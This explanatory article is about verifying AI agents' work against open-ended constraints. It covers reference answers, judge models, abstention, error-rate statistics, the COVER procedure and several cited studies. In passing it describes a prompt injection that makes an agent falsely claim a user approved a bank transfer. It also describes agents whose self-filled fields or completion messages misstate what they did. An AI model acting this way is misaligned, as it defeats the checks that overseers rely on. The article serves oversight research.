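# Checking AI agents' work when no mechanical test exists: external references, second judgements and abstention

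## What an open-ended constraint is, and three ways to check one

An AI agent is an AI model that carries out a task over several steps, using tools such as web search, files or payment systems. The people who deploy an agent set requirements, or constraints, for its work, such as keeping replies short, promising no refunds or citing the relevant regulation. *Runtime Verification of Multiple Natural Language Criteria for Agent Governance* (Pitis, Alamdari and colleagues, 2026) estimates that New York City's MyCity chatbot was subject to more than 2,000 distinct rules. Nobody can check every output against that many rules, so software does most of the checking.

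A mechanical check is a fixed procedure that settles a constraint without interpretation, such as a date comparison or a unit test (a short program that runs a piece of code and compares the result with the expected one). An open-ended constraint has no such check, because whether it is met depends on meaning, degree or value. In *Not Self-Decidable*, a paper on checking agents in regulated industries, Rhodes (2026) notes that a few lines of code can settle whether a firm keeps its logs for twenty-four months, but no amount of code can settle whether "the disclosure is adequate".

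### One briefing, four constraints

Suppose a town council asks an agent for a briefing on whether to lower the speed limit on residential streets. The agent has collision statistics from a trial, a survey of residents, and letters from a drivers' group and a road-safety charity. The briefing must stay under 800 words, report every figure as it appears in its source, treat both sides fairly, and make only recommendations the evidence supports.

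A program can check whether a briefing meets the word limit. Someone first has to decide whether footnotes count, but after that any two correct programs will give the same answer on every briefing.

A program can partly check the figures by pulling each number out of the briefing and searching for it in the folder. But a correct figure can still mislead. Suppose the trial report records that injuries on the trial streets fell from 60 to 45, and that they fell by the same proportion on streets where the limit did not change. If the agent writes that injuries "fell by 25% after the limit came down", the arithmetic is right, but most councillors would conclude that the lower limit caused the fall, which the source does not support. A program that looks for matching text would also reject a faithful report that used "a quarter" where the source has "25%". *Demystifying evals for AI agents*,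 a guide to testing agents from the AI company Anthropic, mentions a real test that penalized the answer 96.12 because the key read 96.124991.

Someone has to read a briefing's arguments to judge whether it is fair. Counting the words each side gets is the obvious mechanical substitute, but a briefing could give each side exactly 300 words and still pair the charity's best argument with the drivers' weakest. Ofcom's *Guidance Notes Section Five* (2025), the British broadcasting regulator's advice on its impartiality rules, says that television and radio broadcasters don't have to give every view equal time. They owe "due" impartiality, where "due" means "adequate or appropriate to the subject and nature of the programme".

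A program can confirm that a citation follows the recommendation, but that doesn't show the cited page supports it. Even a careful reader who checks the page must then decide how much support is enough. One trial in one town might justify a second trial but not a permanent change. Councillors will disagree about how much they need, partly because they weigh injuries against journey times differently.

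Afoud and Wu (2026) point out in *VReAct*, a proposed design for agents with built-in checks, that a mechanical check passes any error it does not cover. Whether a question can be checked mechanically has little to do with how hard it is. As Rhodes notes, a mechanical check can be tedious, while the answer to a question of judgement can be obvious to anyone who reads the text. Lawyers have long made the same distinction between rules (such as a speed limit), whose content lawmakers fix before anyone acts, and standards (such as "drive with due care"), which get their content only when someone judges the conduct.

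A single sentence can contain both kinds of constraint. In an example from Rhodes, a firm must disclose material conflicts of interest within three business days. Checking the deadline takes only arithmetic on two dates, but someone has to judge whether a conflict is "material". It therefore helps to split a broad constraint into narrower questions. Pitis and colleagues treat "Does the response cite the regulation it is applying?" as a question an auditor can answer from the record, whereas a demand for compliance with all relevant securities regulations needs breaking up first. The council could likewise ask whether the briefing states the drivers' objection about journey times. Splitting makes the open-ended part smaller but doesn't remove it, since somebody must still decide whether the narrower questions together cover fairness. Models also make mistakes when sorting constraints into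 the two kinds.

### What each basis adds

Where no mechanical check exists, a checker can compare the output with something outside the model, ask for another opinion, or decline to decide.

An external reference is evidence that the checked model did not produce and cannot alter, such as a measured value, a source document or an expert's answer key. For the 25% claim, it is the trial report. Checking the claim against the report shows that a comparison with other streets is missing. The reference helps because it contains information that the briefing does not. *A Survey on Agent-as-a-Judge* (You, Cai and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways in which a checker that sees only the supplied text can lack what it needs. The text may leave out the state of the outside world, or the verdict may depend on a fact the checker does not have, such as the current prescribing information for a drug.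 Anthropic gives a simple example of the first. An agent may finish with the message "Your flight has been booked", but what matters is whether the airline's database holds a reservation, which a checker cannot determine by rereading the message.

The reference must be something the agent cannot alter. If the agent fills in a field marked "both sides consulted: yes", a checker that reads the field sees only the agent's own claim. A person or a model usually still has to compare the work with the reference. The reference can also be incomplete. *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026), a paper on grading short answers, warns that judges working from references alone inherit the gaps in those references. For fairness, it is unclear what the reference would be. A list of each side's main arguments, in that side's own words, would help, but it would not settle how to weigh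 them.

A second judgement is a verdict from a model or person other than the one that produced the output. Researchers call a model in this role a judge. If the judge reads the same folder as the agent, it has no new facts to work with. It can help only by noticing something the agent missed, which requires the two to make different mistakes. If both mistake a before-and-after fall for an effect of the speed limit, the judge passes the sentence, and the council has paid for a second judgement that repeats the error. Afoud and Wu say that when a model judges its own work, its agreement "conveys nothing".

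The hope that several judges will be more accurate than one goes back to Condorcet's jury theorem of 1785, which Kohli (2026) sets out in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*. If each voter does better than chance and all vote independently, the majority's accuracy approaches certainty as the group grows. Three independent judges who are each right on 80% of yes-or-no questions produce a right majority on about 90%. If the three always err on the same questions, the majority is right on 80%, the same as one judge. Correlated errors are mistakes that judges make on the same items more often than independent judges would, and the value of a second judgement depends mostly on how common they are.

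Abstention means declining to give a verdict or to act, and stating why. It keeps a doubtful verdict from taking effect but gives the council no new information about the briefing. *Cherry-pick Override* (2026), a study of when judges should withhold a verdict, separates producing a judgement from having the authority to release it, so a judge can lean towards "fair" while a separate controller holds the verdict back. Often the checker then escalates, passing the case to a stronger checker, usually a person, who supplies the second judgement.

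An agent can also abstain from only part of a task. *AgentAbstain* (2026), a test of whether agents stop when they should, counts a run as abstention if the agent blocks the problematic step and completes the safe ones. In the council's case, the agent could provide the figures and the arguments and leave the recommendation blank.

The next step depends on the stated reason. Pitis and colleagues note that a checker can ignore a rule that does not apply to the case, but may need to escalate one that applies and that the record does not settle. *Cherry-pick Override* also separates insufficient evidence from conflicting evidence. If the folder holds too little about journey times, someone should fetch more. If two sound studies disagree, fetching more may not help, and someone has to weigh them.

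Declining has a price, which *Second-Order Response Laws for LLM Judges* (2026) puts into a short formula:

loss = P(wrong) + *c* × P(abstain)

A wrong verdict carries a penalty of 1 and an abstention a penalty of *c*, between 0 and 1, so withholding a group of verdicts lowers the total penalty only if more than a share *c* of them would have been wrong. If the councillor's time that each abstention takes up makes its penalty a fifth of that for a wrong verdict, the judge should abstain on the kinds of case where it errs more than one time in five. A judge that abstains on everything makes no mistakes but is useless, so any report of an abstaining judge's error rate should also give its coverage, the share of cases on which it gives a verdict.

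### Counting a judge's mistakes

Suppose the agent writes 100 briefings. A panel of experts reads them all closely and finds 80 fair and 20 unfair. A judge then reads the same 100 without seeing the panel's verdicts.

| Panel's finding | Judge passes | Judge fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fair | 72 | 8 | 80 |
| Unfair | 8 | 12 | 20 |
| Total | 80 | 20 | 100 |

The false acceptance rate is the share of faulty outputs that a checker passes, here 8 of 20, or 40%. The false rejection rate is the share of good outputs that it fails, here 8 of 80, or 10%. *Reliability of Language-Model Judges for Quantitative Scientific Question Answering* (Han, Zhou and Yuan, 2026) defines both rates the same way. The judge makes eight mistakes of each sort, but the first rate is four times the second because there are only 20 unfair briefings and 80 fair ones. A false acceptance puts a slanted briefing in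 front of the council, while a false rejection makes somebody rewrite a briefing that was already fair.

Judge and panel agree on 84 briefings out of 100. That sounds respectable until one considers a judge that passes everything unread, which would agree with the panel on 80. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by measuring agreement beyond what chance would give:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

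Chance agreement is how often two raters would agree if each gave verdicts at random, at their own usual rates. Here both pass 80% of briefings, so they would agree by chance on 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68 of them. Kappa is then (0.84 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.5. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance, which is what the judge that passes everything scores. Vanbelle, Hernandez Engelhart and Blix (2025), in *Measuring Agreement in Diagnostics*, a guide for medical researchers, find kappa easier to grasp through disagreement. Here, a kappa of 0.5 means that the judge and panel disagree half as often as they would by chance, on 16% of briefings rather than 32%.

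When one label dominates, kappa can collapse even though the raters agree on nearly everything. *AdversaBench* (2026), a system for finding prompts that make models fail, describes this known weakness. If 96 of 100 briefings are fair, and a judge wrongly fails two fair ones and wrongly passes two unfair ones, agreement is 96% but kappa is about 0.48, slightly lower than before. Kappa is therefore hard to interpret without the two error rates.

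The bottom row of the table holds a trap. The judge passes 80 briefings, and 80 briefings are in fact fair, so the reported pass rate is exactly right. Sixteen of the verdicts behind it are wrong, and one in ten of the briefings that the judge cleared is unfair. The eight false acceptances have cancelled the eight false rejections. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give the general relation. Write *t* for the true share of good outputs, *A* for the false acceptance rate and *R* for the false rejection rate:

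expected pass rate = (1 − *R*) × *t* + *A* × (1 − *t*)

An imperfect judge's reported pass rate equals *t* only when *t* is *A* / (*A* + *R*), which here is 0.4 / 0.5, or 80%. The judge overstates the agent's quality below that point and understates it above. If the agent deteriorates from 80 fair briefings in 100 to 50, and the judge's error rates stay the same, the judge will pass 45 fair briefings and 20 unfair ones, or 65%. The reported rate falls by only 15 points when quality falls by 30.

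Anyone who has measured both error rates against human verdicts can calculate the true rate from the reported one by subtracting *A* and dividing by 1 − *A* − *R*. Here, (0.65 − 0.40) / 0.5 gives the true rate of 50%. This corrects the average but not the individual verdicts. The corrected average may be enough to compare two agents, but it does not help a council decide whether to rely on today's briefing.

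### The question of order

One possible order is to try a reference first, then a second judgement, then abstention. This ranks the three by the information they add, since a reference brings in new information, a second judgement adds information only to the extent that the judges' errors differ, and abstention adds none. It is less clear whether the order is sound, and published advice does not consistently support it. Anthropic recommends mechanical graders where possible, model graders where necessary and human graders "judiciously", and lists comparison with a reference as one of several methods for a model grader. *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (2026) starts with the judge and accepts its verdict only when a measure of its uncertainty falls below a set threshold. That could well be sensible where looking things up is slow and the judge is usually right, because the best order depends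 on the time and money each check takes and how often it errs, as well as on the information it adds.

A single order of checks doesn't fit the council's briefing well. The trial report is an obvious reference for the figures. For fairness, there may be no better reference than another reader, and for the recommendation, the agent might do best to leave the decision to the councillors from the start.

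## Sorting rules into those code can settle and those it cannot

A town council with four constraints can sort them by hand into those a program can check and those it can't. A bank whose agent makes lending decisions may face thousands, most of them written by outsiders. The bank could ask a model whether code could check each one. Rhodes tested this approach and found that models sort the easy cases almost perfectly but disagree widely about real regulation.

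A single rule can contain both kinds of condition, so developers have to sort each condition separately. For example, a rule might require material conflicts to be disclosed within three business days. Code can check the deadline, but deciding whether a conflict is material takes judgement. Giving code a condition that needs judgement is over-claiming. If a developer does this with "material", the program might pass every disclosure that mentions a conflict at all. Developers can also under-claim by sending a judge a condition that code could settle, such as when they use a model to compare the two dates for the deadline.

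Rhodes considers over-claiming, or giving code a condition it cannot settle, the worse mistake because nobody sees it. The program's "pass" looks like any other, and the condition never reaches anyone who might object. Sending a model a condition that code could settle wastes model calls, which anyone can count. Mistakes become more likely as a rule gains conditions. If a model sorts each condition correctly 95% of the time, and its errors are independent, it will sort all ten conditions in a rule correctly only about 60% of the time.

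### Four models and 832 conditions

The study covers 832 conditions from six sources. Two sources provide clear examples of the two extremes: 120 instructions from IFEval, a test made of instructions that a program can verify, and 80 items from MT-Bench, where someone has to judge how good an answer is. Another 175 conditions come from the EU AI Act, 56 from guidance by FINRA, which oversees American brokerage firms, and 73 from the rules of a credit agent already in use. The remaining 328 are synthetic, with known labels. Claude Sonnet, Claude Opus, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B each labelled every condition as either mechanically checkable or requiring judgement, with no option to answer "unsure".

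Agreement between pairs of models (kappa) was 0.92 to 0.99 on the clear cases, but 0.20 to 0.50 on the 231 conditions from the AI Act and FINRA. At least one model disagreed with the others on 65% of the AI Act conditions and 52% of the FINRA ones.

The models also erred in different directions. The table gives each model's error rates, some of them worked out from the study's other figures.

| Model | Over-claiming, regulation | Under-claiming, regulation | Over-claiming, agent rules |
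|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 1% | 74% | 71% |
| Claude Opus | 6% | 54% | 29% |
| Claude Sonnet | 22% | 12% | 62% |
| Llama 3.1 | 37% | 24% | 46% |

On regulation, GPT-4o almost never assigned a judgement to code, but it achieved this by sending three-quarters of the mechanical conditions to a judge. On the credit agent's rules, it assigned judgements to code more often than any other model. Rhodes suggests that these rules look mechanical because they name data fields, such as "customer_consent_logged", that resemble database columns.

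Much of the disagreement on regulation came from how strictly each model applied the label "mechanical". GPT-4o gave it to 41 conditions and Llama to 145, including all but two of GPT-4o's. On the agent's rules, Llama was the stricter model. It labelled 48 conditions mechanical and GPT-4o labelled 62, including all but one of Llama's. A firm that measured its model's strictness on regulation and corrected for it on the agent's rules would therefore have made matters worse.

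The reliability of these figures depends on who decided the right answers. For the regulatory text, another model decided them from the text alone. For the agent's rules, Rhodes used the rule set's own record of how each condition is graded, and counted the 20 conditions graded by both code and judgement as judgement. Only four of the 24 "judgement" conditions are therefore graded by judgement alone, and a model that calls a mixed condition mechanical is arguably half right. On those four, GPT-4o over-claimed on three and Opus on one, so their ranking stays the same, but four conditions are too few for a meaningful percentage. Even with all 24, the margins of error span about 35 points. All four models over-claimed more on the agent's rules than on regulation, and that pattern is more reliable than the 71% figure.

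As a cross-check, one person sorted 53 FINRA rules without seeing the models' answers. Kappa between the models on these rules was 0.34 to 0.48, and GPT-4o was again the most cautious. But all four models erred mainly in the same direction, under-claiming on 45% to 85% of the mechanical rules and over-claiming on at most 18% of the others. Rhodes attributes this to using whole rules, which code can seldom settle, instead of single conditions. The human labels therefore support the finding that models disagree about regulation, but not that they err in opposite directions. They don't test the reversal, because nobody relabelled the agent's rules in the same way.

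The models may disagree because the conditions are ambiguous, in which case people would disagree about them too. *Toward Robust Legal Text Formalization into Defeasible Deontic Logic using LLMs* (2025) describes an experiment in which coders independently translated legal provisions into formal rules. About 3% of their rules matched in meaning at first, and 26% to 53% matched after the coders agreed on a common set of terms. Writing formal rules is harder than choosing between two labels, but the result suggests that some of the models' disagreement comes from ambiguity in the text.

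Rhodes accepts that some conditions have no right label, but argues that a model responding to the condition itself would not change its answer when only the wording around it changes. Rewording the disputed conditions with fixed templates changed 44% of GPT-4o's labels, against 7% on clear cases, and 33% of Opus's, against 5%. Chance doesn't explain this, since models that had not been updated gave the same labels 97% to 99% of the time when the original wording was repeated months later. But Sonnet was only slightly less stable on disputed conditions than on clear ones, and Llama changed more labels on the clear ones. The study also treats the models' confident tone as evidence against them, which seems unfair because the instructions forbade hedging.

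### Why agreement did not settle it

If no single model is reliable, a firm could use code to check a condition only when all four models label it mechanical. On regulatory text, 33 conditions qualified, and 97% of them were mechanical according to the reference labels, but these 33 included only a fifth of all the mechanical conditions. On the agent's rules, all four models labelled 41 conditions mechanical, and seven of those labels were wrong, so precision fell to 83%. Requiring unanimity removes only the errors that the models do not share, and all four made the same error on these seven. Labelling every one of the agent's conditions mechanical would have been right 67% of the time.

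To test the objection that the original instructions were to blame for the disputes, Rhodes wrote a longer rubric with a four-step decision procedure, five rules for borderline cases and eight worked examples. The share of disputed conditions fell from 65% to 34% on the AI Act and from 52% to 32% on FINRA. Rhodes had decided before the test that a fall of more than five points would support the objection, and the paper reports that the results met this threshold.

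The new agreement was often wrong, though. With the longer rubric, the models agreed on 71 regulatory conditions they had previously disputed, and they were right on 41 of them (58%). Labelling all 71 "mechanical" would have got 53 right. Of the 30 errors, 29 were under-claims, so the models had mostly reached agreement by becoming more cautious. These were hard cases, and a majority vote under the original rubric had got only 49% of them right, so the extra detail helped a little. But when Rhodes replaced the eight examples with eight others that were equally correct, the models agreed on a partly different set of conditions and were right on 76% of them. Someone writing such a rubric can't know which examples will work better. On the credit agent's rules, the share of disputed conditions stayed at 33%.

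The next approach tested the code itself instead of asking for labels. A model writes a check for a condition and the check runs on a set of cases. Another model, the reference judge, gives its own verdict on the same cases. If the two agree on every case, the procedure accepts the condition as mechanical. Of 173 AI Act conditions, it accepted 43 as mechanical, and 79% of those actually were.

Rhodes then split the 43 conditions. For 16 of them, the judge had given the same verdict on every case, so a check that always returned that verdict would have matched the judge without examining anything. All 16 happened to be mechanical. Of the 27 on which the judge's verdict varied, 67% were mechanical, compared with 62% of all conditions with varying verdicts, a difference well within chance. The procedure measured how well code could imitate the judge, and code can imitate a judge's mistakes as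 well as its correct verdicts. The mechanical share was 56% in the group with the lowest agreement and 79% in the group with the highest, so the paper's claim that the share "moves nowhere" as agreement rises is overstated. The split of the 43 is the better evidence.

### The COVER procedure

Rhodes responded with a procedure called COVER ("corroborate then verify"). The four models' unanimous label only puts a condition at the front of the queue. A model then writes a check made of named slots for facts and a rule that combines them. For the disclosure deadline, the slots would be the date the conflict arose and the date of the disclosure, and the rule would compare them. The check must then pass four gates.

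1. Structure: the check must do more than return the value of a single slot. A check for "the disclosure is adequate" whose only slot is "disclosure is adequate" leaves the whole judgement to whatever fills the slot.
2. Groundedness: the slots must draw on fields that the surrounding system produces and the agent cannot write.
3. Sensitivity: changing the value of some slot must change the verdict on at least one record. This removes checks that always pass or always fail.
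4. Invariance: the verdict must stay the same when fixed templates reword the record without changing its meaning. Rhodes found that requiring this on every record, and not just on half of them, raised precision from 67% to 85%.

A condition goes to a judge if it fails any gate, if its check crashes, or if the check needs a field the record lacks. A broken check therefore adds a model call but does not let a violation through.

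The second gate guards against the error most likely to survive a unanimous vote. One rule forbids the credit agent to set "customer_consent_logged" to true without explicit consent. A program can read that field, but the agent fills it in, so the entry is only the agent's own claim that consent was given. COVER therefore rejects any check that relies on the field, even if every model classifies the condition as mechanical.

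*NOMOS* (Yu, Kim and Choi, 2026) describes a gate based on the same principle. It approves or blocks an agent's tool calls using only the results of earlier calls and the user's messages. If a malicious document leads the agent to state that "the user has approved this transfer", that statement does not affect the gate's decision. In a simulated bank, attackers succeeded in 46.5% of attempts without the gate. None succeeded with it, although in 8 of 288 runs the agent still sent an injected payment to someone the customer had paid before.

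A field the agent cannot write to may still need interpretation. A conversation log reliably records what the agent said, but someone has to decide whether it was advice. In COVER a model fills the slots, so filling one can involve a judgement. One of the checks relied on a slot named "agent_gave_restructuring_advice". Rhodes tried to detect such slots by having the model fill each one five times, expecting the answers to vary only where a slot required judgement. The answers to those slots didn't vary, and the method did no better than chance on the 20 conditions tested.

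*Think Before You Act* (2026) avoids some of this by dividing the checks according to where the evidence is. Code computes dates, amounts and counts from tool records, while a separate model answers yes-or-no questions about the conversation, such as whether the user asked for the change. All eight agents tested on telephone-support tasks completed more of them with these checks, but results on airline bookings were mixed. The agents could also revise any action that failed a check, so the gains can't be attributed only to dividing the checks between code and a model.

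COVER's results were modest. Rhodes tested it on the credit agent's 73 conditions, using 36 invented records of agent activity. COVER assigned 20 conditions to code, which removed 27.4% of judge calls, while unanimity assigned 41 and removed 56.2%. COVER wrongly automated three conditions and unanimity seven, giving precision of 85% and 83% respectively. Picking 20 of unanimity's 41 conditions at random would produce three or four errors on average, so COVER seems to have made fewer errors mostly because it automated less. Rhodes had aimed to beat unanimity's precision while removing a similar share of judge calls, and reports that COVER did not achieve this.

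COVER also can't detect when a check covers only part of a condition. For example, one of the agent's obligations has three clauses, but its check tests only one. When Yu and colleagues used a model to turn written policies into rules, 29 of 79 candidate rules for their airline policy and 7 of 53 for their retail policy could not work as written. One candidate blocked every tool, including the two that identify customers, until the customer had been identified. Comparing each rule with the list of available tools was enough to catch such faults.

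A subtler error got through that comparison. A telephone company's policy required the agent to check that a bill was overdue before sending a payment request, but the model produced a rule that forbade payment requests while a bill was overdue. The rule was valid code, but it reversed the policy's meaning. Replaying old conversations exposed the error, because the rule would have blocked 47 of 49 payment requests in runs that had ended well.

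### Newer models and the middle ground

Rhodes is the study's only author. GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 date from 2024, so newer models may well do better. The one reasoning model added later did worse, over-claiming on 92% of the agent's judgement conditions, but it had only 14 billion parameters, so its result is weak evidence about the best systems.

A larger trial with a newer model is somewhat encouraging. Dang, Goh and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Code, Broken Contributions?*, had Claude Opus 5 read the contributor guidelines of 12 open-source software projects. The model extracted 1,759 rules, kept the 823 that were mandatory, within a contributor's control and open to inspection, and wrote a check for each. Two software engineers examined 150 of the checks and accepted about 87%, after weighting for project size. The most common fault was that a check applied to cases its rule did not cover.

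The order of the questions affected the sorting here too. When the model decided whether a rule was in scope before deciding what evidence the rule needed, it let judgement rules through, so Dang and colleagues made it decide on the evidence first. Their audit covers only rules that became code, so it can't show how many mechanical rules the model wrongly discarded. Rules about commit messages and test files are also much easier to turn into code than rules about adequate disclosure.

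Only 294 of the 823 checks determine exactly whether a rule was followed. The other 529 test for a visible sign of compliance. For example, the web framework Django requires the subject line of each change to be in the past tense, and the check looks for a verb that ends in "-ed" or appears on a list of 118 irregular forms. Its results matched a human-style reading of the verb on 99.6% of 3,661 subject lines. Another project requires imported code to carry a compatible licence, but its check counts code as imported only if it is in a particular folder, so it misses imported code anywhere else. Both rules would be labelled "mechanical", but only comparing each check's results with a careful reading shows which check is reliable.

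Two labels may therefore be too few. *TellOnce* (2026), a system that turns a user's corrections into lasting rules for a coding agent, sorts rules into four groups. A program checks some rules, and a model judges others. If a rule is clear but the system can't validate a reliable check for it, the rule stays as guidance to the agent. Ambiguous rules stay inactive. Rules in the last two groups aren't forced into checks that don't fit them, but they also go unenforced.

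### When a judge misses what code would catch

A study of computer networks shows that under-claiming can be unsafe too, so sending every doubtful condition to a judge carries some risk. The case for doing so is that models often over-claim, and the usual objection, expense, is weakening. The small verifier built by Pitis and colleagues answers 1,000 yes-or-no questions about a text of some 4,000 tokens in under two seconds.

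Zhang, Huang and Qiu built a system in which agents reconfigure routers but cannot declare their own work finished (*Can AI Agents Deliver Verifiable Network-Wide Outcomes Across Authority Boundaries?*, 2026). A trusted component queries the routers after each change and records the source, command, output and time. The agents cannot create or alter these records. The system accepts the work only if fixed checks pass and a model acting as judge approves the evidence.

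Tests of the judge used 24 altered sets of records, four made from each of six sound sets. In each group of four, one contained an outdated snapshot of the network, one attributed output to an unlisted command, one included an observation that a later observation contradicted, and one presented a monitoring summary as raw device output. All 24 passed the system's existing checks, which had no rule against these defects.

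GPT-5.4 mini and GPT-5.3 Codex Spark each judged every set three times and gave the same verdict each time. Both accepted the six sound sets and all 24 altered ones. A simple rule-based program also accepted the six sound sets but rejected all 24 altered ones. Asking either model again, or asking both, would have cost more without finding any of the defects.

The comparison was uneven because the authors wrote the program for exactly these four defects and did not show it to the judges. Its perfect score shows that code can catch the defects once somebody has described them. It would miss others, because each rule checks for one known pattern. For example, a rule about outdated snapshots would not catch a compromised router that reports a current, plausible but false state. The program would also miss an operator's failure to request an important observation.

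This experiment gives no evidence that judges help with defects nobody has described in advance, though they are supposed to. Zhang and colleagues say a fair test would need unfamiliar, independently labelled records whose interpretation is truly unresolved.

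## Grading with and without an answer key: 4,530 answers about solar cells

Counting a judge's mistakes requires knowing the right verdicts, so Han and colleagues tested judges on questions about solar cells that a program can answer from a table of measurements. The judges graded the same 4,530 answers with the answer key, with passages from the scientific literature, and with neither. The best judge was almost perfect with the key, but passages on the right subject hardly helped it.

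### A key computed from 45,441 records

Perovskite solar cells use a family of crystals that laboratories can make in many variants. Tens of thousands of papers report measurements of these cells, especially their efficiency (the share of the light's energy that a cell turns into electricity). Han, Zhou and Yuan (2026), in *Benchmark for Structured Retrieval-Augmented Generation in Perovskite Photovoltaics*, assembled 45,441 records of individual cells. Human curators had already collected 40,889 from papers up to 2021. A language model extracted the other 4,552 from later papers, and the researchers discarded any extracted records whose voltage, current and efficiency were inconsistent.

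They then filled question templates from the table to get 755 questions. Of these, 200 ask for the highest efficiency reported in one named paper. The rest draw on several papers, often many, and ask, for example, for the median efficiency of a type of cell, the number of papers that combine two materials, or which of two materials does better and by how much. A database query computes the correct answer to each question, and grading uses fixed tolerances. A median must be within 5% of the computed value, and a count must match exactly.

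A small open model, Qwen3-14B, answered every question in six set-ups. In one, it had no sources. In four, a search system gave it eight passages of about 300 words each. In the last, it had the passages and could also query the table of measurements in SQL, a database language. Overall, 20.4% of the answers were correct, and the share ranged from 4.2% with no sources to 52.6% with the database.

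Three judges then graded the answers: Claude Opus 5.5, Qwen3-14B itself and the smaller Qwen3-8B. In the "passages" condition they saw whatever the answering model had retrieved, including any database queries and their results.

| Judge | Given | Kappa | False acceptance | False rejection | Reported accuracy (true: 20.4%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Key | 0.982 | 0.1% | 2.3% | 20.1% |
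| Claude Opus 5.5 | Passages | 0.576 | 8.9% | 33.2% | 20.8% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Neither | 0.557 | 11.1% | 30.7% | 23.0% |
| Qwen3-14B | Key | 0.673 | 10.3% | 16.6% | 25.2% |
| Qwen3-14B | Passages | 0.226 | 30.1% | 40.9% | 36.0% |
| Qwen3-14B | Neither | 0.087 | 45.7% | 41.1% | 48.4% |
| Qwen3-8B | Key | 0.621 | 17.0% | 7.3% | 32.5% |
| Qwen3-8B | Passages | 0.248 | 25.6% | 44.5% | 31.7% |
| Qwen3-8B | Neither | 0.112 | 58.0% | 22.4% | 62.1% |

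Opus made fewer than 30 mistakes in 4,530 verdicts with the key, and about 630 with passages. The comparison slightly overstates the key's advantage, because the judges apparently received the tolerance rule only along with the key. A judge who doesn't know that a median may be off by 5% could reject an answer that the program accepts. But not knowing the tolerance can't explain why Opus accepted hundreds of wrong answers.

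The key mattered more than the size of the judge. Both small models had a higher kappa with the key than Opus had without it. *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025) similarly reports that small models grade almost as people do when given a reference answer. Still, the small judges made plenty of mistakes with the key, although they only had to find a number in a few sentences and compare it with another.

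Without the key, and given only the question and the answer, both small judges ranked the system with no sources first, although it was the worst of the six. Qwen3-14B accepted 67.9% of that system's wrong answers and Qwen3-8B accepted 91.3%. Opus ranked all six systems correctly with the key, and with passages it swapped only two that were less than a point apart.

Repeating the grading would not have exposed these problems. When Han and colleagues had 300 answers graded again, at least 97% of the new verdicts matched the earlier ones in every condition. A judge without the key can grade very consistently and still misjudge about a third of the correct answers.

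### Why relevant text was not a reference

Suppose an answer gives the median efficiency of some type of cell as 16%, and the judge has eight passages, each reporting one such cell, with efficiencies from 12% to 20%. Even if the eight cells were a random sample, they would show only that the median very probably lies between 12% and 20%. An answer of 14% would fit them about as well as 16%, but at most one of the two can be within the 5% tolerance.

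The real passages were worse than a random sample because a search system picks text that resembles the question. One search set-up tended to favour passages about record efficiencies. For questions that span many papers, Han and colleagues found that the eight passages covered less than 5% of the papers needed.

Evidence is relevant if it concerns the same matter as the claim, and decisive if, read correctly, it is compatible with only one verdict. A simple test of decisiveness is whether the evidence would have been different had the claim been false. For a median, the computed key passes this test but the eight passages fail it, however accurate each one is. A judge that fetches passages only when it is unsure would have the same limitation.

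On questions about a single paper, Opus accepted 30% of the wrong answers when given passages and 35% without them, even though keyword search found a passage from the right paper at least 94% of the time. These questions are about the *highest* efficiency in the paper, and a paper usually reports many cells, including untreated ones for comparison. A passage can confirm that the paper reports 16.5%, but it often can't show that no other cell did better. The whole paper might be enough to settle the question.

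Shah, Kakade and Patel (2026), in *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?*, compared how well LLM judges caught the same mistakes with relevant evidence and with decisive evidence. They wrote 48 answers, each citing an internet standard that a newer one had replaced. Four judges first saw the titles, dates and abstracts of the old and new documents, without any statement that one replaced the other. The judges caught 31, 37, 43 and 46 of the 48 mistakes. When they also saw a line from the publisher's index giving the cited document's status, each caught 47 or 48.

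The index line also reduced false alarms. In another 48 answers, a newer document had amended the cited one without replacing it, so the citation was still valid. When the judges saw only the texts, each wrongly objected to between six and nine of these answers. With the index line, three judges objected to none and the fourth objected to four. A program that looked up the index would have made no mistakes. The judges followed the index even where it had gaps.

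Judging from relevant text worked much better here than in the solar-cell study. A replacement usually repeats much of the older document's abstract, so close resemblance is a good clue that one document replaced the other. Eight passages about solar cells contain no comparable clue to a median. A judge's accuracy with relevant text therefore depends on how reliably the text indicates the fact in question, which is hard to know in advance.

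### Errors that cancel

When given passages, Opus marked 20.8% of the answers as correct. The true figure was 20.4%, so Opus would look like an excellent judge to anyone who compared only the totals.

About 924 of the 4,530 answers were correct and 3,606 were wrong. Opus rejected 33.2% of the correct ones, or about 307, and accepted 8.9% of the wrong ones, or about 321. It therefore accepted about 938 answers in total, close to the number that were correct, but about a third of those it accepted were wrong.

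By the formula from Lee and colleagues, reported accuracy equals true accuracy only when true accuracy is 0.089 / (0.089 + 0.332), or about 21%. The combined true accuracy of the six systems happened to be very close to that.

Han and colleagues call the match a "mirage", which is a little too harsh, because Opus with passages also came close on individual systems. Its estimates were 52.2% for the database system, against a true 52.6%, and 13.1% for one of the search systems, against 13.6%. Its averages were therefore useful for comparing these systems, though nobody could have known that without the answer key.

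These results also show that correcting a reported average can make it less accurate. Opus accepted 26.0% of the wrong database answers and rejected 24.2% of the correct ones, compared with 8.9% and 33.2% across all six systems. Using the overall rates to correct the database system's score would give (0.522 − 0.089) / (1 − 0.089 − 0.332), or 75%. The system was right 52.6% of the time, so the uncorrected score of 52.2% was almost exact. A correction needs error rates from the same kind of answer, because a judge's error rates can change when the system it grades does.

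Some researchers openly rely on a judge's errors cancelling out. *LLMpedia* (2026), which has a language model write an encyclopedia and then checks its claims, reports that 68.4% of the claims in its main sample are true. People who reviewed the judge's verdicts disagreed with some of them, but the disagreements "largely cancel in aggregate". The main review covered 99 claims, split equally among those the judge had called supported, refuted and undecided, whereas the judge called only about 1% of the full sample refuted. The errors may therefore not cancel in the full sample unless the calculation weights each group by its share of that sample.

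### Answers that came from a database

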